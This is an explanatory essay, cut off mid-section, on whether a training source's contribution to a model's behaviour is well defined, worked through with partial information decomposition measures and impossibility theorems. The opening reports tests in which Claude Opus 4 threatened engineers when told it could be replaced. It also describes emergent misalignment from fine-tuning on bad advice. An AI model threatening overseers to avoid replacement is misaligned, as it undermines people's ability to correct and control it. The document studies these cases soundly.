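# Is there a well-defined unique contribution of a training source to a model's behaviour?

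## What is being asked when a behaviour is credited to a training source?

Training data attribution is the study of how particular parts of a model's training data affect what the model does. A large language model acquires its behaviour from text in stages. Pretraining uses an enormous body of general text, much of it from the internet. Later training, often called fine-tuning or post-training, uses smaller collections that a developer has chosen for a purpose. When the finished model repeats a false claim or behaves badly, the developer wants to know which text caused it in order to fix the model. People who supplied data may want to know how much it contributed so that they can be paid for it. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) addresses this problem, using patients' medical records as an example.

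Claims that credit a behaviour to a training source often take the form "the model became misaligned because of dataset A", where misaligned means acting against the intentions of the people who built the model or use it. In May 2026, Anthropic made a prominent claim of this kind about its model Claude Opus 4, which had sometimes threatened engineers in tests the year before when told that they could replace it. Anthropic believed that "the original source of the behaviour" was internet text portraying AI as evil (Euronews, 2026).

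The technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is more guarded. It says the model "most likely" picked up its expectations about AIs from science fiction. It also points to a gap in the safety training, the vast majority of which was ordinary chat, without examples of the model using tools to act on its own. The explanation therefore has two parts, and it is not obvious how to determine how much each contributed. The evidence is also indirect. When the researchers trained a model on 14 million tokens (word fragments) of new stories about well-behaved AIs, its misaligned behaviour became much rarer. This is good evidence that stories can reduce the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the older stories had increased it, because the experiment did not remove them.

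"Because of A" can mean at least three things here:

- A was enough: training on A would have produced the behaviour without the other data.
- A was necessary: without A, the behaviour would not have appeared.
- Some definite amount of the behaviour was A's own. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, the pretrained model and the failure to correct it are "largely responsible", and "largely" only makes sense if responsibility comes in amounts.

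Families of methods differ in whether they look for sufficient or necessary data. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) contrasts coresets, which are small subsets that can stand in for the full training set, with influence estimates, which identify examples whose removal would hurt performance even when plenty of other data remains. Given several equally useful examples, a typical coreset method keeps one and skips the rest as redundant, while most influence methods give them all similar scores.

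### Retraining on a subset

The most direct test of such a claim is to train the model again on different data. A *source* is any part of the training data treated as a unit, such as an example, a document, a dataset or everything that one contributor supplied. A *behaviour score* is a number that represents the behaviour, such as the share of misaligned answers to a fixed list of questions. The value *v(S)* is the behaviour score of a model trained on the set of sources S, minus the score with none of them. Everything outside S stays the same, including the starting model and the training procedure. The notation is close to that of *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026), which treats the outcome of training as a function of the datasets included.

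Researchers do sometimes actually run this experiment. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared two 6.9-billion-parameter language models, one pretrained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. On questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On a second set of questions, the rates were 40% and 22%. Filtering therefore lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the first set and 18 on the second.

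We can't conclude that the remaining 31% came from other sources, because a model that answered at random would score 50% with two options per question. A score shows an effect only when compared with a baseline, which is why v(S) is set to zero for the model with none of the sources. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) argues that many attribution methods have no explicit baseline and so struggle to explain, for example, why a model gave one output rather than another.

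The obvious obstacle is computing time. Each of the runs by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips. Two sources require four runs, one for each subset, including the empty one. Ten sources require 1,024 runs, or about 20 million chip-hours at the same rate, and pretraining data contains far more than ten documents.

Training also involves chance. It starts from random settings and takes the data in a random order, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models. For v(S) to be a single number, it has to be an average over runs. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, the number of models needed to measure the effect of removing one example grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many models. In an experiment in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), with a small neural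 network and a dataset about concrete, removing different single examples gave nearly indistinguishable spreads of results, and the differences showed only in the means of a very large number of runs. For single examples, then, v(S) may exist but be very hard to measure. Whole datasets are easier because their effects tend to be larger.

### Two sources that overlap

Take an invented case in which chance and cost play no part. A and B are two fine-tuning datasets of harmful advice, the behaviour score is the share of misaligned answers, and someone has trained enough models to know all four values exactly:

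| Sources in training | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 |
| A and B | 0.50 |

The *train-alone effect* of a source is the effect of training on it without the other sources under study. It is 0.40 for A and 0.30 for B. This measure helps show whether a source was enough by itself. Training on A alone produces four-fifths of the full 0.50.

The *leave-out effect* of a source is the fall in the score when the model is retrained without that source. For A it is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, and for B it is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. This helps show whether a source was necessary for the behaviour; without A, the model would still have three-fifths of its original score.

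Neither pair adds up to 0.50. The train-alone effects sum to 0.70, which is 0.20 too much, and the leave-out effects sum to 0.30, which is 0.20 too little. With two sources, both gaps equal v(A) + v(B) − v(A and B), the net overlap between them. Adding up the train-alone effects counts this overlap twice, while adding up the leave-out effects omits it. So even with no measurement error, one person could credit A with 80% of the behaviour and another could credit it with 40% from the same four numbers.

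The leave-out effect might be read as at least A's own part, since B could not make up for it. Yang and colleagues describe removal in roughly this way. They say that taking an example out suppresses only its unique information, while the information it shares with other examples stays in the training set. They illustrate this with a fitted curve that passes exactly through a data point. Deleting the point leaves the curve unchanged, even at a test location right beside it, because the neighbouring points keep the curve where it is. This is a fair criticism of leave-out effects as a measure of everything a source does. Whether they measure what a source does *uniquely* is a separate question, and the extreme cases are a better guide to it than the numbers above.

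### Duplicates and complements

Suppose first that B is an exact copy of A and that the second copy adds nothing. Then v(A), v(B) and v(A and B) are all 0.50. Either source alone is enough to produce the full effect, so neither is necessary. The train-alone effects sum to 1.00 and the leave-out effects sum to zero. In practice, a second copy also adds training steps, so real copies fit this case only roughly.

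The zeros also occur with more than two copies. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) calculates leave-out effects in an idealised setting where one example from a cluster teaches the model everything the cluster can teach. If every cluster has at least two examples, every example in the training set has a leave-out effect of exactly zero. A developer who took zero to mean "safe to delete" and removed every such example at once would delete the entire training set.

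Real data can come fairly close to this. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data makes a model behave badly in general. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of a set of 5,900 examples of bad advice was about enough to produce the full rate of misalignment, while removing a random 20% of the set barely changed that rate.

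Complements are the opposite extreme. Suppose v(A) and v(B) are both zero and v(A and B) is 0.50, so the behaviour appears only when both sources are present. The train-alone effects sum to zero. Each source's leave-out effect is the whole 0.50, so the leave-out effects sum to 1.00, twice the behaviour to be explained. A's 0.50 can hardly be attributed to A alone, since A does nothing without B. A leave-out effect can therefore include what a source contributes only in combination with others, so it fails as a general measure of what is unique to the source.

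| Case | Sum of train-alone effects | v(A and B) | Sum of leave-out effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The invented case above | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Complements | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports a real case near the complementary end. Researchers fine-tuned a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and various known cities, and the model could then state that the unnamed city was Paris. No single distance identifies a city, but once there are plenty of distances, any one of them is probably dispensable, so the case fits pure complements only loosely.

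Both measures can fail at once on mixtures like that. Heidari and colleagues built a reasoning task in which a model must chain several steps of arithmetic, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Different groups of training data teach different steps, and several groups teach the same step. In an idealized version with two steps and two interchangeable groups for each, training on any one group would not produce the ability, because the other step would be missing. Removing any one group would change nothing, because the other group that teaches the same step would remain. Every train-alone effect and every leave-out effect would be zero, even though the four groups together account for the whole ability.

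Both patterns also occur outside artificial tasks. *ProxySPEX* (2025) searched for interactions among training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. It found redundancy among highly similar images, and also combinations of images from different classes that had a joint effect on the classifier.

### Mutual information

A version of this puzzle arises in information theory. *Mutual information* is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Suppose Ann sees how a fair coin landed and reports the result to someone who did not see it. If she always tells the truth, her report removes all the uncertainty, so it carries one bit about the coin. If she answers at random, it carries zero bits, and if she is right three times out of four, it carries about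 0.19 bits. In symbols, I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X), where T is the target (the coin), X is the source (the report), H(T) is the initial uncertainty about the target, and H(T|X) is the average uncertainty left once the source is known.

If Bob saw the same coin and is also truthful, his report and Ann's are duplicates: each carries one bit, and together they still carry only one. The reports are complements if Ann and Bob each report on a different coin toss and the question is whether the two coins match. Neither report alone carries any information about the answer, since the other coin is still fifty-fifty, but together they give the answer. Mutual information measures how much information is in each report and in the pair, but by itself it does not determine how much of the total is Ann's alone.

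### What "well defined" requires

A training source's contribution is well defined if it exists, is unique, and does not depend on arbitrary choices, such as how the datasets are named. It may not exist, because the properties required of a measure can contradict one another. Even when they are consistent, several formulas may satisfy them all and still give different answers, in which case the contribution is not unique.

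Many choices are not arbitrary, though, and the answer should change with them. Ghorbani and Zou argue that the value of data depends, and should depend, on the learning algorithm, the measure of performance and the rest of the training set. For instance, an example that matters for predicting whether a patient falls ill may matter less for predicting when. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) group the choices into a *specification*: the behaviour being measured, the change made to the data, and the training process that turns the changed data into a model. They used an image classifier simple enough for them to calculate the effects of such changes very accurately. Ranking the training examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them more weight. Neither ranking was a mistake, because removing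 an example and giving it more weight are different changes to the data.

The specification has to cover details that are easy to overlook, such as whether removed documents are replaced. When Tice and colleagues filtered out discussion of AI, they repeated other documents to keep the training set at its original size. Leaving it smaller would have been a slightly different experiment.

By this standard, the leave-out effect of A in the invented case is well defined. With a fixed specification and an average over enough runs, it is 0.20. The train-alone effect, 0.40, is equally well defined. But people usually want an attribution to give the part of the 0.50 that was A's own, and it is doubtful that this part is well defined, because even knowing all four values of v does not single out one figure for it.

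Four tools are commonly used or discussed for measuring a training source's contribution. Partial information decomposition splits the mutual information between several sources and a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts, where synergistic information is available only from the sources together. The Shapley value is the average change in score when a source joins the training set, taken over every order in which the sources could join. An influence function estimates, without retraining, how the behaviour score would change if the weight of one training example changed very slightly. A datamodel is a simple function that predicts the behaviour score from the list of training data included, and researchers fit it to the results of many training runs on different subsets.

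## What is unique information, and why are there so many definitions of it?

Partial information decomposition (PID) is the only one of the four tools that has a quantity called "unique information", so it is the obvious place to look for the part of the 0.50 that was A's own. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced the method. With two sources, it splits the information into four parts, or atoms:

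- redundancy (R), which A and B each give on their own
- the unique information of A (U_A), which A gives and B does not
- the unique information of B (U_B), which B gives and A does not
- synergy (S), which A and B give only in combination

If Ann and Bob truthfully report the same coin toss, the one bit they provide is all redundancy. If they report different tosses and the question is whether the coins match, the one bit they provide together is all synergy.

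PID applies to variables that can take more than one value, such as Ann's report. A training dataset is fixed text, so treating it as a variable requires further choices. For now, suppose the numbers in the running example are bits, so A carries 0.40 bits about some target, B carries 0.30, and the two together carry 0.50.

### Three equations and four unknowns

Any information that A carries is either available from B as well or not, so v(A) is the sum of R and U_A. The same goes for B, and the two sources together give all four atoms:

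- v(A) = R + U_A
- v(B) = R + U_B
- v(A and B) = R + U_A + U_B + S

Three equations cannot fix four unknowns. As James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield (2018), in *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints*, put it, this leaves one degree of freedom: a value for any one atom determines the other three. In the running example, everything can be written in terms of R:

- U_A = 0.40 − R
- U_B = 0.30 − R
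- S = R − 0.20

Now suppose that no atom can be negative, since it is hard to say what a negative amount of information would be. Then R must be at most 0.30, or U_B would be negative, and at least 0.20, or S would be negative. Any value of R from 0.20 to 0.30 satisfies all the equations.

| Atom | Lowest R | Halfway | Highest R |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| U_A | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
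| U_B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

A's unique information can therefore be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.20, or 20% to 40% of the total. More precise measurements of v would not narrow this range, because the three values were already exact.

The same reasoning gives limits on U_A for any two sources with non-negative atoms. U_A is at least v(A) − v(B), or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of A's train-alone effect and A's leave-out effect. The two limits are equal in some cases, such as exact duplicates and pure complements, but they usually differ.

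The train-alone effect of A from the previous section is v(A), which equals U_A + R. Subtracting the second equation from the third shows that the leave-out effect, v(A and B) − v(B), equals U_A + S. The leave-out effect of 0.20 in the running example could therefore be all unique information, or half unique information and half synergy.

Neither pair of effects added up to 0.50 because the two train-alone effects count R twice and omit S, while the two leave-out effects count S twice and omit R. The net overlap of 0.20 is R − S, and the measured values are not enough to determine R or S separately. Yang and colleagues' claim that removing an example suppresses only its unique information holds only when there is no synergy, because removal takes away the synergy too.

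### Three or more sources

With three sources, A, B and C, some information might be available from A alone and also from B and C together, but not from B or C separately. This information is redundant between A and the pair BC, and it is also synergistic within that pair. Williams and Beer gave each such possibility its own atom. Each atom corresponds to a list of the smallest groups of sources that are each enough to supply the information, so this example is written {A}{BC}. No group on a list contains another, because if A is enough, A and B together are enough too.

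For three sources there are 18 such lists. Seven have a single group, from {A} to {ABC}. Nine have two groups: three like {A}{B}, three like {A}{BC} and three like {AB}{AC}. The other two, {A}{B}{C} and {AB}{AC}{BC}, have three groups.

Williams and Beer arranged these lists in a *redundancy lattice*, an ordering in which the information lower down is easier to obtain. The bottom list, {A}{B}{C}, represents information that any one source supplies, and the top list, {ABC}, represents information that requires all three. A redundancy function assigns to each list the total information that all its groups share, including everything below it in the lattice. Subtracting the atoms below a list leaves that list's own atom.

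They asked for a few basic properties in a redundancy function:

- The order of the sources makes no difference.
- Adding a source never increases the redundancy, and leaves it unchanged if the new source already contains one of the others.
- The redundancy of a single source is simply its mutual information with the target.

These requirements connect the atoms to measurable quantities, but they give only one equation for each non-empty set of sources. As sources are added, the number of atoms grows much faster than the number of equations.

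| Sources | Atoms | Equations | Numbers left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 | 151 |

With three sources, leave-out effects also become harder to interpret. The leave-out effect of A is the sum of the five atoms in which every group includes A: {A}, {AB}, {AC}, {AB}{AC} and {ABC}. Only {A} is unique information. The train-alone effect of A is also a sum of five atoms, {A} and four kinds of redundancy.

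Most of the disagreement is already present with two sources, where only one number is missing.

### Redundancy as the smaller amount

Completing a PID requires defining one more quantity, and researchers have proposed many definitions. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches since 2010 and report no general consensus on which is best.

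The simplest is the minimum-mutual-information rule, which Adam Barrett proposed for variables with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions:

R = min( v(A), v(B) )

In the running example R is 0.30, so U_A is 0.10 and U_B is zero. The rule always gives the highest redundancy that non-negative atoms allow. It is practical because it needs only v(A) and v(B) to fix R, whereas the other measures below need at least each source's joint distribution with the target. But it fixes R by assumption. James and colleagues set it aside because the less informative source never has any unique information, however different its content is from the other's.

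Williams and Beer's own measure, I_min, makes the comparison separately for each value t that the target T can take:

R = Σ p(t) · min( I(T=t; A), I(T=t; B) )

Here p(t) is the probability of t, and I(T=t; A) is the average of log₂[ p(t|a) / p(t) ] over the values a that A takes when T = t. It measures how strongly A indicates t, on average, when T = t. I_min takes the smaller of the two sources' values of this quantity for each t, then averages over t. One source can be more informative than the other for some values of the target and less informative for others, so both can have unique information.

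### Two independent bits

The standard test case is the *two-bit copy*. Ann truthfully reports the result of one fair coin flip, Bob does the same for another, and the target is the pair of results, which has four equally likely values: HH, HT, TH and TT.

Ann's and Bob's reports each carry one bit about the pair, and together they carry two. The equations give U_A = U_B = 1 − R and S = R, so R can be anything from 0 to 1. Intuitively, R should be 0, because Ann and Bob saw different coins and so each has one unique bit.

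I_min gives a different answer. Suppose both coins land heads. Ann's report of heads doubles the probability of HH from 1/4 to 1/2, so it gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit about HH. Bob's report also gives one bit, so the smaller of the two figures is one bit. The same is true for the other three outcomes, so the average is one bit too. R is therefore 1, each source has zero unique bits, and the remaining bit is synergy. The minimum-mutual-information rule gives the same result, since min(1, 1) = 1.

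Malte Harder and colleagues objected that I_min detects when two sources give the same amount of information, rather than the same information. They proposed an *identity property*: when the target is a copy of the two sources, the redundancy should equal the mutual information between the sources. For two independent coins that is zero, so Ann and Bob each have one unique bit. Liardi and colleagues report that 13 of the 19 measures they compare give zero redundancy when the target copies independent sources. However, *Reconsidering unique information* (2014), by Rauh and colleagues, proved that no measure can satisfy both the full identity property and Williams and Beer's requirements while keeping all atoms non-negative for three or more sources.

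### Unique information as an advantage in decisions

In 2014, Nils Bertschinger and colleagues defined unique information using decision problems in which a person sees either source A or source B, chooses an action, and receives a reward that depends on the action and the target. A has unique information relative to B if, in at least one such problem, the best strategy using A gets a higher average reward than the best strategy using B.

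Blackwell's theorem, a classic result in statistics, gives an equivalent condition. B is at least as useful as A in every decision problem exactly when adding noise to B could reproduce A's relation to the target (Kolchinsky, 2019, *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*). Suppose Ann always reports a coin flip correctly and Bob is right three times out of four. Anyone with Ann's reports can imitate Bob's by reversing a random quarter of them, so Bob can have no unique information.

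This condition determines whether unique information is zero, but not how much there is otherwise. For the amount, Bertschinger and colleagues used the formula now known as BROJA, after the initials of the five authors:

U_A = min over Q of I_Q(A; T | B)

Q ranges over all joint distributions of A, B and T that preserve how A relates to T and how B relates to T in the real distribution. The relation between A and B can vary. I(A; T | B) is the information A adds about T once B is known, which is the leave-out effect of A. BROJA is therefore the smallest leave-out effect compatible with how each source separately relates to the target.

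There is a good argument for using the minimum. Suppose unique information depends only on those two separate relations, as the decision-problem reading suggests. Then U_A must be the same in every distribution Q. The leave-out effect in each Q is U_A + S, so if S cannot be negative, U_A cannot exceed the smallest leave-out effect across all Q. BROJA sets U_A equal to that upper limit.

In the two-bit copy, the target determines both coins, so only one joint distribution is possible once the relations of A and B to the target are fixed, and BROJA has nothing to minimise over. Ann's report adds one bit to Bob's, so U_A = 1. Likewise, U_B = 1, and R and S are zero. BROJA therefore gives the intuitive answer, unlike I_min.

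It also gives plausible results on real data. *Computing the Unique Information* (Banerjee, Rauh and Montúfar, 2017) applied it to 1994 US census records, where the target was whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Most of the information that race and occupation gave about income was unique to occupation. The information from education and sex had redundant and synergistic parts of about equal size.

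### Sources that take turns

*Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (Finn and Lizier, 2018) gives an example that shows the trouble with BROJA, restated here in terms of Ann and Bob. On each toss of a fair coin, one of them, chosen at random, sees how it landed and reports it truthfully. The other says "I didn't see". Each one's reports carry half a bit on average, and together they carry one bit.

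BROJA gives neither of them any unique information, and R and S are each half a bit. This is because Ann's reports relate to the coin in exactly the same way as Bob's, so neither has an advantage in any decision problem. For example, a gambler who hears only Ann does as well in the long run as one who hears only Bob. BROJA reaches its minimum in an imaginary world where Ann and Bob always see the coin on the same tosses.

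In fact, on every toss either Ann or Bob supplies the whole bit and the other supplies nothing. Finn and Lizier therefore conclude that all the information is unique, with half a bit from each. Someone paying for both reports would hardly regard half the information as duplicated. James and colleagues also report the criticism that BROJA artificially correlates the sources and so overestimates redundancy. They cite Robin Ince's game-theoretic argument that two sources can have identical relations to the target and still have unique information.

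BROJA measures whether one source could replace the other over the long run, while Finn and Lizier ask which source supplied the information on each occasion. Both are reasonable meanings of "unique", so I don't think either side has made a mistake in reasoning.

Now suppose Ann and Bob each report the toss of a different biased coin. The coins are independent, and each lands heads about 11% of the time, so one toss carries about half a bit. If the target is the pair of results, the totals are again one half, one half and one. But BROJA now gives each of them half a bit of unique information, rather than zero as in the previous example. So even someone who has settled on BROJA cannot calculate unique information from v(A), v(B) and v(A and B) alone.

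### Keeping or cutting the link between the sources

Two further measures try to avoid BROJA's artificial correlation. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, keep the same two relations to the target but make the sources independent of each other once the target is known. To do this, they replace A with a new variable A′ that relates to T exactly as A does. For any given value of T, A′ is drawn without regard to B. Then:

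- U_A = I(A′; T | B)
- R = I(A′; B)

This is a closed formula that requires no search over distributions. In the two-bit copy, it gives each source one unique bit. When Ann and Bob take turns, it gives each a quarter of a bit, halfway between the BROJA value and Finn and Lizier's.

Lyu and colleagues say that their formula satisfies all the axioms and desirable properties on their list. Liardi and colleagues point out a serious flaw: it can give a source unique information even when the other source is identical to it. Suppose Ann is right about a fair coin three times out of four, and Bob simply repeats whatever Ann says. Each report carries 0.189 bits, and so do the two together. Plainly, all of it is redundant. The formula, however, compares Bob's report with a redrawn version of Ann's whose errors are independent of his. The two versions agree only 62.5% of the time, which gives:

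- R = 0.046
- U_A = U_B = 0.143
- S = −0.143

The flaw disappears if Ann is always right, because there are then no errors to redraw. But there is usually noise, and a measure of a source's own contribution should give zero for a perfect copy. The formula can pass Lyu and colleagues' tests because their version of the second requirement above states only that adding a source never increases redundancy, and omits the last clause, that adding a duplicate leaves it unchanged.

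The same calculation shows why BROJA is hard to improve on without allowing negative synergy. Like BROJA, the Lyu formula depends only on how each source relates to the target. By the argument for the minimum, any such measure that gives more unique information than BROJA must produce negative synergy in at least one case.

The dependency-constraint measure of James and colleagues takes the link between the sources into account. They ask how much the information about the target rises when the relation between A and T is added to a model that starts without it. The answer depends on which other relations the model already contains, and they define U_A as the smallest rise. This always comes down to the smaller of two values of I(A; T | B), calculated in different simplified models:

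- one that keeps only the relations A–T and B–T
- one that keeps A–T, B–T and also A–B

In each case the model is the most random (maximum-entropy) distribution that has the relations in question. In the first model, this makes A and B independent given T, so the first value is the same as Lyu and colleagues' formula. The second value is zero when the sources are identical, so taking the smaller of the two values avoids the flaw.

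When Ann and Bob take turns, this measure also gives each of them a quarter of a bit. James and colleagues justify the figure by noting that in some contexts a quarter of a bit is the most either source can add. They concede that its practical meaning is hard to see, whereas BROJA can be interpreted in terms of gambling.

### Negative unique information

Finn and Lizier's own measure drops the requirement that atoms be non-negative. It works *pointwise*, looking at one combination of outcomes at a time. Suppose the sources take the values a and b and the target takes the value t. The information that a gives about t is h(a) − h(a|t), where h(a) = −log₂ p(a) and h(a|t) = −log₂ p(a|t). The first term is larger when a is a rarer observation, which rules out more possibilities. The second is larger when a is an unusual thing to observe given t, so that it counts against what actually happened.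 Finn and Lizier take the overlap of each term separately:

r = min( h(a), h(b) ) − min( h(a|t), h(b|t) )

R is the average of r over all combinations of outcomes, and the other atoms follow from the three equations.

In the two-bit copy, h(a) and h(b) are both one bit. The target reveals both coins, so h(a|t) and h(b|t) are zero. R is therefore 1 and neither source has unique information, as with I_min. Finn and Lizier defend this result by arguing that what matters is how much probability a report removes, not *which* wrong answers it excludes. When the truth is HH, Ann's report rules out TH and TT, while Bob's rules out HT and TT. Both leave HH with a probability of 1/2. This position is consistent, but it means that two people can give "the same" information by reporting on two unrelated coins.

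The negative atoms are stranger. Take the case where Ann always reports a fair coin correctly and Bob is right three times out of four. With non-negative atoms, the equations leave no freedom here: 0.189 bits are redundant and the other 0.811 are unique to Ann. Finn and Lizier's measure instead gives:

- R = 1
- U_A = 0
- U_B = −0.811
- S = 0.811

Finn and Lizier interpret Bob's negative figure as unique *misinformation*, since his reports, unlike Ann's, are sometimes wrong. If Bob answers at random, his unique information falls to −1 bit and Ann's is still zero, even though she is the only one who knows anything. They acknowledge that such results may look unusual at first. The measure has advantages, including that it works for any number of sources, but it seems a poor choice for deciding how much credit Ann deserves.

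### The AND gate under eight measures

An AND gate provides a simple case for comparing the measures. A and B are independent fair bits, and the target is 1 only if both are 1. The target's uncertainty is 0.811 bits, and A and B together remove all of it. If A is 0, the target must be 0, but if A is 1, the target still has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing A therefore leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, so v(A) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311, and v(B) is the same. With non-negative atoms, each source's unique information can be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits.

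| Measure | R | U_A and U_B (each) | S | Unique bits each in the two-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | 0.311 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Minimum mutual information | 0.311 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| BROJA | 0.311 | 0 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Griffith and Ho | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.311 | 1 |
| Ince | 0.104 | 0.208 | 0.292 | 1 |
| Dependency constraints | 0.082 | 0.230 | 0.270 | 1 |
| Lyu and colleagues | 0.082 | 0.230 | 0.270 | 1 |
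| Finn and Lizier | 0.561 | −0.250 | 0.750 | 0 |

James and colleagues give the values for I_min, BROJA, Ince's measure and their own measure. The Griffith and Ho redundancy value comes from Kolchinsky, and the remaining figures follow from the formulas.

BROJA gives zero unique information because A and B relate to the target in the same way. This allows a distribution Q in which A and B are always equal, so A adds no information about the target beyond what B provides, even though A and B are independent in the real gate. In Lyu and colleagues' formula, the redrawn A′ agrees with B two-thirds of the time. Since both are fair bits, they share 0.082 bits of information.

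The remaining two measures define overlap differently. Ince's is pointwise and counts overlap only where the relevant terms have the same sign, so that helpful and misleading information never cancel. Griffith and Ho consider every third variable that adds no information about the target once you know either source, and define redundancy as the most information about the target that any such variable can carry. For the AND gate, the variable that carries the most is whether at least one input is 1. Kolchinsky notes that the original paper wrongly gave this redundancy as zero.

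The table also shows that agreement between two definitions on one example doesn't reliably predict agreement on another. BROJA and I_min give the same values for the AND gate but completely different values for the two-bit copy.

### What the 2026 review found

Liardi and colleagues checked 19 measures against 20 or so proposed properties, supplying a proof or a counterexample wherever the answer was not already known. BROJA satisfies the most, with 16, and Ince's measure the fewest, with five. These counts are a poor way to rank the measures, because many of the properties imply one another and a critic of BROJA would not want some of them. For example, one of BROJA's 16 is that unique information depends only on how each source separately relates to the target, which the example of taking turns gives reason to doubt.

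Ten of the 19 measures guarantee non-negative atoms for two sources. Only those ten are certain to give a U_A between 0.10 and 0.20 in the running example, and their values can still differ within that range.

Eight of the 19 measures, including BROJA and the dependency-constraint measure, provide a full decomposition for two sources only. Banerjee and colleagues suggest grouping the variables to get down to two. To find what is unique to one dataset among a hundred, one could treat the other 99 as a single source and return to the three equations. That avoids the enormous lattice, but the equations still leave one number free, so one still has to choose a measure to fix it.

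## Can any definition meet all the reasonable requirements?

Each measure described so far gives a strange answer in at least one example. Several theorems show that certain requirements contradict one another, so even a new formula could not satisfy them all. The main results involve four requirements that each look reasonable on their own.

### The four requirements

In the formulas below, R[T] is the redundancy between sources A and B about the target T.

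*Non-negative atoms* means that no part of the decomposition falls below zero:

R, U_A, U_B, S ≥ 0

With three sources, the same goes for all 18 atoms. The atoms are meant to be shares of mutual information, which is never negative because a source cannot, on average, increase uncertainty about the target.

The *identity property* covers targets that are simply a copy of the two sources:

R[(A, B)] = I(A; B)

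It keeps equal amounts of information from counting as the same information. Many researchers ask only for a weaker version, *independent identity*, which requires R to be zero when A and B are independent.

The *target chain rule* concerns targets with more than one part. Suppose a witness describes a car. What the description tells you about the make and colour equals what it tells you about the make, plus what it tells you about the colour once you know the make. Mutual information always obeys this rule, and the target chain rule asks the same of redundancy:

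R[(T₁, T₂)] = R[T₁] + R[T₂ | T₁]

The last term is the redundancy about T₂ when T₁ is fixed at one value, averaged over the values of T₁. The rule lets people work out the answer for a complicated target from the answers for its parts.

*Re-encoding invariance* requires the atoms to stay the same when someone relabels the values of a variable. For any one-to-one relabelling f of the target:

R[f(T)] = R[T]

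Relabelling the sources should not change the result either. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecast. It would be incoherent to feel sure of a warm day when the forecast is in Celsius but unsure when it is in Fahrenheit. All 19 measures that Liardi and colleagues reviewed meet this requirement.

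### Three bits that do not fit into two

Rauh and colleagues proved the oldest of the theorems, in *Reconsidering unique information*, with a single example. Ann and Bob each toss a fair coin and truthfully report the result. Carol sees both coins but reports only whether they match (the *exclusive-or* of the two results). The target is all three reports together.

| Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|
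| heads | heads | same |
| heads | tails | different |
| tails | heads | different |
| tails | tails | same |

The four rows are equally likely, so the target contains two bits. Any two columns determine the third, but they are independent of each other. For example, knowing that Ann's coin landed heads leaves Carol's report fifty-fifty.

The proof works out what the atoms have to be:

1. Ann's and Bob's reports determine Carol's, so the target is just a relabelling of the pair (Ann, Bob). They are independent, so by re-encoding invariance and the identity property they share zero bits about the target. The same goes for Ann and Carol, and for Bob and Carol.
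2. All three people cannot share more than two of them do. The atoms {A}{B}{C}, {A}{B}, {A}{C} and {B}{C} are therefore all zero.
3. Bob's and Carol's reports together reveal Ann's. Applying the identity property to Ann on one side and the pair on the other, Ann shares her whole bit with the pair. None of it can be in the atoms from step 2, so {A}{BC} is one bit.
4. By the same reasoning, {B}{AC} and {C}{AB} are one bit each.

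That makes three bits, but the target has only two, so the remaining atoms must add up to −1 bit. The negative atom is {AB}{AC}{BC}, the information that any two people can supply. The total redundancy of those three pairs includes all three one-bit atoms and cannot exceed two bits, so this atom must be −1 bit or lower.

Matthias and colleagues found a shorter argument. Each person carries one bit about a two-bit target, so if no atom is negative, at least two people must overlap. But by Step 1, no two of them do. This version needs only independent identity, works for three or more sources, and makes explicit the re-encoding invariance that Rauh and colleagues had assumed implicitly.

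The example is awkward because one bit is repeated somewhere among the three reports, yet no two reports repeat each other, and the lattice has no atom for this kind of redundancy. Liardi and colleagues credit this diagnosis to later work by Rauh. Such redundancy cannot occur with only two sources. In that case BROJA, the measure based on decision problems, has non-negative atoms, the identity property and re-encoding invariance.

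### One target in two orders

Dropping the identity property, which has no counterpart in ordinary information theory, does not remove the difficulty. Matthias and colleagues proved that non-negative atoms, the target chain rule and re-encoding invariance cannot all hold, even with two sources. This conflict is more troubling because mutual information has all three properties.

We return to Ann and Bob, without Carol. The target now has two parts: how Ann's coin landed and whether the two coins landed the same way. Under the chain rule, either part can come first.

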